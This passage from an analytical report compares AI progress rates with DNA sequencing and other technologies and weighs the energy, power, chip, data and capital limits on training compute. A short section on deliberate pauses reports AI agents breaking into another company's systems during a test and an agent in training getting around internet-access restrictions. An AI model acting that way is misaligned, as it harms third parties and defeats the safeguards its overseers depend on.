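| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5x | 6 | about 250x |
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–1987 | 2x | 7 | 128x |
| Solar capacity | 2001–2010 | 1.5x | 9 | 38x |

The supercomputer figure is the nine-month doubling found by Pilz and colleagues. Its total comes from a fitted trend, which can differ greatly from a comparison of individual machines. The leading supercomputer of 2025 had only a little over 50 times the performance of the 2019 leader.

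Training compute has grown much faster than the other technologies did, even though Epoch AI compared its long-run trend with their peak years. However, the training compute figure covers the largest single projects, while the sequencing estimate covers the output of a whole field. The closest AI equivalent is the industry's total computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, the same rate as sequence data. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly, at 2.5x a year since 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate.

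### OpenAI's comparison of efficiency

Four years earlier, OpenAI had compared AI with other technologies by efficiency instead of amounts. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained open-source versions of these networks until each reached AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and counted the operations. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as many operations.

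OpenAI described this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. It compared this with doubling times of 10 months for DNA sequencing (2.3x a year), two years for transistor density (1.4x) and six years for solar energy (1.1x). AI software ranked second of the four, well behind sequencing.

The result depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x, or 1.6x a year. Hernandez and Brown also had to smooth the schedule by which the networks' learning rates fell, a seemingly minor change that often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

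Later estimates for language models place AI software higher in the ranking. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, twice as fast as in OpenAI's study. Because Ho and colleagues measured a different task by a different method, the two results do not show that software progress sped up after 2019.

### Costs and efficiency side by side

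The next table covers only reductions in what it takes to get a fixed result, whether the saving is in money, time or compute.

| What fell or improved | Yearly factor | Years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per genome, 2007–2011 | 5.5x | 4 | 923x |
| Compute for a given language-model loss, at an 8-month halving | 2.8x | 10 | 33,000x |
| Cost per genome, 2005–2015 | 2.6x | 10 | 12,000x |
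| Cost of training a model to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5x | 7 | 590x |
| Time to solve mixed-integer problems, hardware held fixed | 1.9x | 21 | 680,000x |
| Cost per genome, 2001–2022 | 1.8x | 21 | 181,000x |
| Compute for AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 7 | 44x |
| Transistor cost | 1.65x | 38 | over 100 million x |
| AI chip price-performance, 2016–2025 | 1.5x | 9 | 37x |
| Computing per dollar, all kinds | 1.5x | about 60 | tens of billions x |
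| Cost of solar modules, 1956–2013 | 1.15x | 57 | 2,330x |

AI chips continue the longest rapid price decline in the table, though their yearly rate of improvement looks unremarkable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year for six decades. Several other technologies in the table improved faster for a time, but none has a comparable total gain.

Solvers for mixed-integer programs are the best precedent for fast progress in software alone. These programs are optimisation problems, such as scheduling, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers. Hernandez and Brown cite a test of successive commercial solvers on 1,892 such problems, in which speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The test's designer was the chief executive of a company that sells one of the solvers, so he had a reason to show large gains. But he stopped each attempt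 after 30,000 seconds, which understated the gains by making the early solvers look faster than they were.

A later study cited by Ho and colleagues found that better algorithms gave a speed-up of only about 50x between 2001 and 2020, or 1.2x a year. It also found that many problems that once took more than a day could be solved in under two minutes, which the researchers considered the more important advance. The 1.9x figure is therefore uncertain, and it is not typical of software. In a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, also cited by Ho and colleagues, 30–43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, and many others stagnated.

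### Sequencing's best decade against software efficiency

The fastest ten years in NHGRI's series run from July 2005, when sequencing a genome cost $16,180,224, to July 2015, when it cost $1,363. The cost fell about 12,000x, or 2.6x a year. If the compute needed to reach a given language-model loss halves every eight months, it halves 15 times in ten years, a fall of about 33,000x, or 2.8x a year.

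Software is slightly ahead of sequencing. Its total gain over ten years is 2.8 times larger, a difference equal to one year of progress at the software rate. Sequencing costs halved every 8.9 months over the decade, so a small error in the eight-month estimate for software would reverse the order. The error could be large, since the 95% interval in Ho and colleagues' study, 4.5 to 14.3 months, implies a ten-year gain of anywhere from about 340x to more than 100 million x.

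Compute is also only part of the cost of training a model. The price of sequencing a genome reflects every improvement in machines, chemicals and methods, so the closest AI equivalent is the cost of training a model to a fixed capability. That cost falls as chips get cheaper and software improves. Chip price-performance has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a gain of about 16x per decade. The table multiplies this hardware gain by several estimates of software progress.

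| Basis of software estimate | Software, per year | Software, ten years | Software and chips, per year | Software and chips, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models trained at constant scale | 1.6x | 110x | 2.1x | 1,800x |
| Experiments that undo past innovations | 2.1x | 1,700x | 2.8x | 27,000x |
| Language-model loss | 2.8x | 33,000x | 3.7x | 520,000x |
| Benchmark scores | 6x | 60 million x | 7.9x | 970 million x |
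| Highest catch-up estimate | 60x | 6 × 10^17 x | 79x | 10^19 x |

In its best decade, sequencing improved 2.6x a year, or 12,000x in total. With the lowest estimate of software progress, AI is slower than that even when the gain from chips is included. With the 2.1x estimate, software alone is slower than sequencing, but software and chips together are faster. With any of the three higher estimates, AI is faster with or without the gain from chips.

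A rate as fast as the one in the last row must slow down within a decade, whatever happened to earlier technologies. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates recent progress over about two years. If its headline rate lasted ten years, the compute needed to match the result of a training run as large as Grok 4's would fall from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to less than 10^9. A model with a billion parameters uses more than that to produce one token.

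Few direct measurements of dollar cost cover more than a year or two. The longest, from the nanochat project, shows the cost of training GPT-2 falling 590-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year. The cost of DNA sequencing fell about 2,700-fold in its fastest seven years, from April 2005 to April 2012, or 3.1x a year. This comparison may understate progress for bigger models, because GPT-2 is tiny by present standards and some efficiency gains grow with scale. But unlike most of the software estimates, it does not depend on extrapolating a curve.

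The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that AI's progress is almost unprecedented. The cost of training a model to a given capability has probably fallen about as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did in that technology's best decade, and possibly much faster. Very few other technologies have improved at close to that rate.

### The bias towards the fastest measure

A writer who wants an impressive comparison can pick the fastest of AI's many measures of progress. Hernandez and Brown give an early example. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, another image-recognition network, had fallen about 10x. In a public contest, the dollar cost of training to the same accuracy fell 184x in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The fall in cost also reflected cheaper cloud computing, better use of the chips and the removal of any waste in the first entry.

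The growth rate of training compute also depends on which models are counted. Among notable language models of all sizes, training compute grew 9.5x a year between 2017 and 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of that growth came from language models catching up with the largest systems in other areas of AI. Among the largest language models, the rate was about 5x a year after mid-2020. For OpenAI's main GPT models alone, the estimate is 10.9x a year, but it is based on only five models and its uncertainty interval runs from 4x to 63x.

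The rates differ most between training efficiency and the price of running models. *Recent and Forecasted Rates of Software and Hardware* lists yearly improvements of 2.5x to 2.8x for training efficiency and a median of 40x for price. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 280x fall over two years in the price of matching GPT-3.5, but notes that this figure is not directly comparable with the AlexNet result.

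Reported rates can also be wrong by accident. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 3x a year, and cites Hernandez and Brown among its sources. But Hernandez and Brown found a 44x reduction over seven years, which is 1.7x a year. At 3x a year, the reduction would have been about 2,200x.

Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates exaggerates progress even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten measures all have a true rate of 3x a year, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 in its natural logarithm. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest estimate would typically be 3 × e^(1.54 × 0.5) = 6.5x, more than twice the true rate.

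Very fast rates rarely last, so a fair comparison is between each AI record and DNA sequencing's fastest period of the same length.

| Length of record | Sequencing's fastest fall, per year | AI record of similar length, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.6x | Price of answering a benchmark question: 13x |
| 7 years | 3.1x | Compute for AlexNet's accuracy: 1.7x; cost of matching GPT-2: 2.5x |
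| 9 years | 2.7x | AI chip price-performance: 1.5x |
| 11 years | 2.4x | Compute for a given language-model loss: 2.8x |

AI leads in the three-year and eleven-year comparisons and trails in the other two. The 13x figure is Roodman and Bye's average, and new performance levels help keep it high. The table also favors sequencing, because it uses sequencing's best period of each length, chosen with hindsight.

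### Does an unusual rate have to slow?

Hardly any technology has improved this fast for long, which may suggest that AI will soon slow down. DNA sequencing seems to support this. After July 2015, the cost per genome fell only about 1.15x a year. A forecaster who extended the previous ten years' trend would have predicted about $2 for May 2022, but the actual cost was $525.

Growth in sequence data slowed as well. If output had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown about 145,000x in the following decade. But by October 2015 the raw data in the public archives was doubling only every 20.6 months, or growing 1.5x a year, according to *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*. The archives held a small part of all the data produced, so total output may have grown faster.

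Growth in AI computing power has slowed before, too. Frontier training compute grew 6.9x a year between 2010 and mid-2020, but 4.2x a year after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to early experiments using little of the available computing power, which let developers expand them quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and required large dedicated clusters. Growth in newly sold computing power has also slowed since 2023.

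These cases show that fast growth can slow abruptly, but its rarity alone is weak evidence that it will. The small number of fast technologies shows only that a randomly chosen technology is unlikely to improve 2.8x a year. To estimate how long a technology that has already done so for a decade will continue, we have to look at how long other fast trends lasted, and there are very few of them. Improvement in sequencing slowed sharply, while transistor costs kept falling quickly for almost four decades.

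The slowdown in DNA sequencing is also weaker evidence that AI will slow down than it seems, because we identify sequencing's fastest decade in hindsight. Progress after the fastest decade in any record is usually slower, since otherwise a later decade would have been the fastest. Nobody can yet know whether the last ten years will be AI's fastest.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues for the opposite default, that forecasters should work out what caused recent growth and assume the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. This is a sensible starting point for the next few years, and it fits the finding that older data improve forecasts of technology costs. But there is such a reason for training compute, because most of its growth comes from spending, which can't outgrow the economy forever. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if funding stopped rising, growth in the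 computing power of training systems would fall from 3.55x a year to 1.4x. Matching the projected growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

A better reason to doubt the parallel with sequencing is that the sequencing burst came mostly from one change of method, whereas AI progress comes from spending, chips, algorithms and data. Spending grows 3.5x a year, price-performance 1.4x and software 2.8x, so effective compute grows about 14x a year. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow 3.9x a year.

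*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds, however, that most of the software gain requires continued growth in compute. If software progress fell to the 1.6x a year seen in small models at constant scale, effective compute would grow only 2.2x a year. This would be a severe slowdown for AI, but still faster than almost any other technology in the historical data has improved.

Research effort is also rising in AI, whereas NHGRI's funding for its sequencing centres fell during the burst. Tadepalli cites one estimate that AI laboratories' headcount has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release, and another that it has almost doubled each year. More researchers can sustain a fast rate even as ideas get harder to find. Hernandez and Brown quote economists who found that keeping up Moore's law came to require over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.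 At their recent pace, AI laboratories would increase their staff that much in three or four years. Moore's law is therefore a good precedent for sustaining progress by adding researchers, but not for adding them this fast.

AI systems might eventually supply much of that effort themselves. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* notes that earlier analyses found self-reinforcing software progress plausible but uncertain, and that needing larger training runs could hold it back. The historical cases offer little guidance on this. The closest is computing, where engineers have long used computers to design better ones, yet computing per dollar grew at a roughly constant rate. But people still had to supply the ideas for those designs.

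## Studies of physical limits and supply

Whether AI's growth can continue depends partly on limits set by the physics of chips and by the supply of electricity, hardware and money. Researchers have estimated these limits directly.

### The energy ceiling on chips

Erasing one bit of information always releases some heat. Landauer's principle sets the minimum at *k* × *T* × ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. No chip that erases bits can use less energy per erased bit, however small its transistors.

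Conventional chips use far more. Heat disturbs the charge that represents a bit, so a transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times the minimum to hold the bit reliably. A chip also has to charge the wires between its transistors, and it loses that energy as heat too. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added these two costs to estimate the least energy that a calculation could need on a conventional (CMOS) chip:

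energy per calculation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge a wire takes up per volt. For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose a range of values that future chips might reach. For example, a 4-bit calculation might need 30 to 3,000 switches, and chips might run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges.

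Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips can perform at most 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit calculations per joule. They assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit calculation takes 16 times as much energy, and the limit for 16-bit work is 2.9 × 10^14 calculations per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 per joule at 16 bits, so conventional chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100 before they reach the limit.

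The table shows how long that would take if efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, the past rate the paper cites. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in each direction.

| Position of the ceiling | Gain over the H100 | Years from 2023 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 41x | 14 | about 2037 |
| Central estimate | 207x | 21 | about 2044 |
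| One standard deviation higher | 1,040x | 27 | about 2050 |

Practical limits may arrive sooner. The formula covers the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, but a chip also spends energy fetching data. By the paper's figures, reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times the energy of a 16-bit calculation. In an industry roadmap, the spacing between transistors is also projected to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The ceiling doesn't apply to reversible designs, which would recover energy instead of losing it as heat, but these would require a very different kind of chip.

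Electricity also limits price-performance, because even a free chip would need power. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and about $3,000 to run for five years. If the chip were free and 207 times as efficient, the same work would cost about $15 instead of $33,000, a 2,300-fold improvement. At the recent rate of 1.49x a year, that improvement would take 19 years. Neither calculation gives a reason for chip progress to stop before 2030, so any earlier slowdown would have to come from engineering problems or supply.

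### Electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several inputs would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
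| Latency | Nine-month run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Given all the constraints together, the study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the estimated size of Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's September 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, gave 10^29 FLOP as the likely result of current trends. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the update.

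The 2024 study projected that electricity would run short first. Its estimate started from the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. The study projected that chips would become 4 times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last 3 times as long. Power would then have to grow by 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3), or about 200x, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

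The update projected that the largest runs would need about 10 gigawatts for half as much compute as in the 2024 calculation. Run length probably explains much of the difference. If runs didn't lengthen, the 2024 calculation would give 17 gigawatts instead of 6.

The study assumed that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts and leave 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

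Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year). According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts. If growth continues at that pace, the record would go from 1.1 to 6 gigawatts in about two years and to 10 gigawatts in less than three. By January 2026, all the world's AI chips together needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A single training run in 2030 might need about as much power as the entire industry did at the start of 2026.

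Getting power in time is a bigger obstacle than paying for it. The 2024 study estimated that power would cost 40% as much as the chips by 2030, which developers could afford. But new transmission lines take about ten years, connecting a power plant to the US grid takes about five, and getting transformers can take two. Developers can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants beside their data centres, which takes under two years, or by dividing a training run among several sites.

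In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the update, Epoch AI judged that electricity was unlikely to hold back training before 2028. That may have been too confident, since an analyst at the research firm Omdia already listed power and grid connections among the bottlenecks in April 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative*, 2026). Local opposition may also add delays. Many candidates campaigned against data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*.

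### Chips and memory

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that the main obstacles to making more AI chips were limited supplies of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 in December 2024, and planned 60% yearly growth through 2026. Based on such plans, Epoch AI projected that output would grow 30% to 100% a year.

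The 2024 study's assumptions about chips now look cautious. It calculated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. It had passed 15 million by January 2026. If it keeps growing 2.6x a year, the rate for 8-bit computing capacity in the year to mid-2026, it will reach 100 million around the start of 2028. Even at 2x a year, it would get there before the end of 2028.

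*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) projects that the number of physical chips will rise from about 20 million in August 2026 to 200 million by the end of 2028, doubling every nine months. But Epoch AI's nine-month doubling refers to computing power, which also grows as individual chips get faster, so the number of chips will probably rise more slowly.

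Manufacturers have to package chips before shipping them, so shipments are an indirect check on packaging capacity. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Packaging evidently didn't prevent this growth, but one quarter for one product doesn't measure the industry's total capacity.

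Memory is the clearer shortage. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported in spring 2026 that Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027. Samsung's profit margin had reached a record 72%. Meta raised its spending plan for 2026 partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. The price of renting Nvidia chips had also risen about 48% in a few months, according to the Omdia analyst. So far the shortage has made computing more expensive but has not stopped supply from growing.

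### Data and latency

The largest known training datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web held about 500 trillion, so developers could use about 30 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, they would also make their models 30 times as large, so training compute could grow 900-fold, to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The study estimated that images and video could roughly double the available data, though nobody knows how much training on them would improve a model's other skills.

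The 2025 update projected that human-written public text would last until at least 2027 but might run out before 2030. It relied more on data generated by models. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems yielded trillions of tokens of generated training data. Generating data takes compute, and the 2024 study estimated that it might double the total compute needed for a run. A shortage of text could therefore increase the compute needed for training instead of setting a fixed limit, at least in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. The estimates for data span a factor of more than 3,000, the widest range in the table, so they do little to narrow the forecast.

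Latency, the delay before a result is ready for the next step, would limit training runs only at sizes far beyond those expected for 2030. Developers train models on large batches of data, and the system must finish updating the model after one batch before it can start the next. More chips can process a larger batch at once, but beyond a certain size, larger batches bring little benefit. If data centres across the United States shared a run, and each update took 110 milliseconds because signals had to travel around a fibre-optic loop twice, the system could make at most 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is about 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

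### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year forecasts totaled $720–740 billion, close to the $725 billion they had planned in spring. Tom's Hardware calculated that the spring figure was a 77% rise on 2025.

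A rough calculation shows how much extra computing this buys. The long-run improvement in price-performance is about 1.35x a year, so:

growth in computing bought = 1.77 × 1.35 = 2.4x a year

With the more recent improvement of 1.49x a year, the result is 2.6x. Both results fit the growth of about 2.5x a year in Epoch AI's sales data. Part of the extra spending covered higher component prices and so added no computing.

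Either result is about half the past growth rate of frontier training compute, 5x a year. Spending growth may also be slowing. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest data centre companies. Those figures are 1.4x to 1.6x the total of about $730 billion for 2026, though the Bank of America estimate may cover more companies. With price-performance improving 1.35x a year, the computing these companies buy would grow only 1.8x to 2.2x.

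The next generation of chips may also bring a smaller improvement. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian report from November 2026 on Epoch AI's estimates, says that Nvidia's GB300 can do 8 times as much agentic work as the H200, but that the coming Vera Rubin chip would do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300.

The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own income. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. LaC News24 reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Investors are also becoming more selective. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its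 third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

Strong demand still supports the spending. Understanding AI finds that revenue from AI has more than kept pace with investment. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But growth of 77% a year can't last long at this scale. Understanding AI puts capital spending by five large companies at 2.3% of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025. At 77% a year, their spending would pass 10% of today's GDP in less than three years.

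### How training can outgrow the supply of chips

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of computing if each run uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer, but both methods have a limit.

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way. Total capacity was growing 2.3x a year. If training compute grows 5x a year and run length stays the same, the largest run's share grows 5 ÷ 2.3 = 2.2x a year, reaching a quarter of world capacity in about three years and all of it in less than five. The 2024 study's best guess was that the largest US company could put about 26% of the country's AI capacity into one run. Training compute could therefore keep growing faster than total capacity only until around 2028.

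It could run out sooner if companies need more chips to serve customers. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI scaled back its video generator, Sora, in 2026 to free computing power for other services. Epoch AI argues that companies still have a reason to balance training and inference, because a better-trained model needs less inference for the same result. In its example, a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training cuts inference by nine tenths, the company needs only 10 units of each, and its total falls from 101 to 20. This is a good argument against a collapse in training, but companies that have already balanced the two can't raise training's share much further.

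Developers have less to gain from longer runs because chips and methods keep improving. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and can't change its chips or methods once training begins. Starting earlier gives more training time but worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, the effective compute of a run lasting *L* years is proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year and software 2.8x, technology improves 3.9x a year. Then *g* = ln 3.9 = 1.37, and the best length is 0.73 years, or about nine months. If the developer's budget also grows 3.5x a year, waiting becomes more valuable and the best length falls to between four and five months. Slower progress would make longer runs worthwhile.

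According to the 2025 update, recent reports suggested that frontier training runs had settled at around two months. Extending them to nine months would multiply training compute by 4.5, but only once. If the supply of computing grows 2.4x a year, this would keep training compute growing 5x a year for about two years. Once developers had used up both methods, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of computing.

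### Lead times

Larger investments also take longer to complete. Another essay by Epoch AI estimates the lead time at each scale, meaning the time between planning a project and using the result:

| Investment in computing | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | about 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
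| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. The essay argues that this matters because investors won't risk a thousandfold increase at once. They will pay for a smaller step, wait to see whether the resulting models make money, and then decide on the next. As each step takes longer, investors wait longer for that evidence.

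In mid-2025 OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of computing, and this was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.6x a year.

Most of Epoch AI's estimated delay of about five years comes from letting the waits accumulate from one investment to the next. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 factors of ten, so adding one year per factor of ten just once would delay the cluster by less than two years. The delay also shrinks if companies order the next data centre before the last one has made money, because the steps then overlap.

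The lead times are well supported, but the evidence from 2026 is against the assumption that investors wait for results before paying for the next step. Companies raised their spending plans during the year, and Fitzgerald reports that Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments by the end of September. Construction can also be faster than usual, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the added time per tenfold increase might be only four months.

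### Projections of compute growth

Forecasters broadly agree that growth will slow at some point, but not when or by how much.

| Forecast | What it covers | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest feasible training run | 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Frontier training compute | 4–5x a year until 2030, reaching about 10^29 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, lead times | OpenAI's stock of computing | A trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035 instead of 2030 |
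| Eli Lifland, May 2025 | Frontier training compute | 4.5x a year until 2028, falling to 1.55x over 2028–2031 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Computing power of training systems | A fall from 3.55x to 1.4x a year if funding stops rising |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI scaling | "Appreciable slowing" from 2027 |

Epoch AI argues that no single obstacle looks strong enough to stop a trend that has lasted since 2010. Companies had already planned the clusters needed up to 2028, and AI developers' revenue was growing 2–3x a year. If that growth continued, it would justify training clusters costing more than $100 billion. Epoch AI regards investment as the main uncertainty, because companies will keep spending only if better models earn enough.

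Lifland, a forecaster who contributed to the *AI 2027* scenario, accepts rapid growth until 2028 but expects companies to reach the limit of what they can invest. In his notes, he is also cautious because he expects training runs to stop getting longer and thinks reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful attempts at a task, is harder to scale up than pre-training.

Ord gives an earlier date. He argues that each improvement from reinforcement learning costs much more than the last. Developers could scale it up cheaply while it was a small part of training, but once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole run several times more expensive. If costs keep rising this way, the investment behind further growth becomes harder to justify.

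These forecasts differ less about 2030 than their growth rates suggest. If training compute has followed Lifland's path since Grok 4 in July 2025 and growth slows smoothly from 2028, the largest run would still reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. The next 400-fold increase would then take almost 14 years at 1.55x a year, compared with 4 years at 4.5x.

The starting point is uncertain, however. If no developer had trained a model much larger than Grok 4 by the end of 2026, training compute would then have to grow 4.5x a year, without slowing, to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

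The supply figures fit Lifland's timing best. Developers can probably keep increasing training compute by 4–5x a year until about 2028 by giving training a larger share of their chips and making runs longer. After that, growth would have to slow towards the rate at which supply grows, which is 2.4x a year at 2026's rate of investment and about 1.4x if spending stops rising. Software progress would probably slow as well.

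### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also choose to stop training even when they have all the chips and money they need. OpenAI did so in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

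Short pauses like these have little effect on a yearly trend. When training compute grows 5x a year, it grows about 6% in two weeks and about 50% in three months. Suppliers also keep delivering chips during a pause, so a developer can recover some of the lost time by starting a larger run afterwards. A shortage of chips or power, by contrast, leaves the developer with less compute when training resumes.

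A long pause across the industry could do more lasting damage to growth, because companies would have less reason to order the next round of chips and data centres. Fitzgerald forecasts a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 unless there is serious "pacing" of the AI market.

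## Models of research effort and automation

If growth in chips and spending slows after 2028, effective compute can keep growing at its present rate only if software improves faster. Whether it does depends on how much progress extra research brings and whether AI systems can do that research.

### Steady progress from growing effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the growth of a technology into two parts:

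growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Many models of economic growth treat research productivity as constant. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year, and 18 times as many researchers would make that percentage 18 times as large.

Moore's law contradicts this. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment manufacturers, then dividing the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

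The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which spending is counted. A narrow measure, which weights each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives an 8-fold fall, and a broad measure gives a 26-fold fall. Incomplete early records would exaggerate the fall, so the economists included companies that are no longer prominent, such as Fairchild. They also found that research productivity fell about 5% a year for crop yields, and 41-fold since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole.

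Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", objects to treating exponential growth as the norm. By its count, chips have doubled in density 25 times since the early 1970s and are now about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did, so it is unsurprising that it takes more people. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. But the finding that each doubling takes more researchers still matters for AI, where the question is whether progress can continue at the same yearly multiple.

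### Returns to research

The returns to research, *r*, link total effort to software efficiency:

software efficiency = constant × (total research effort to date)^*r*

If effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for some time, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates:

*r* = log(yearly factor of efficiency) ÷ log(yearly factor of effort)

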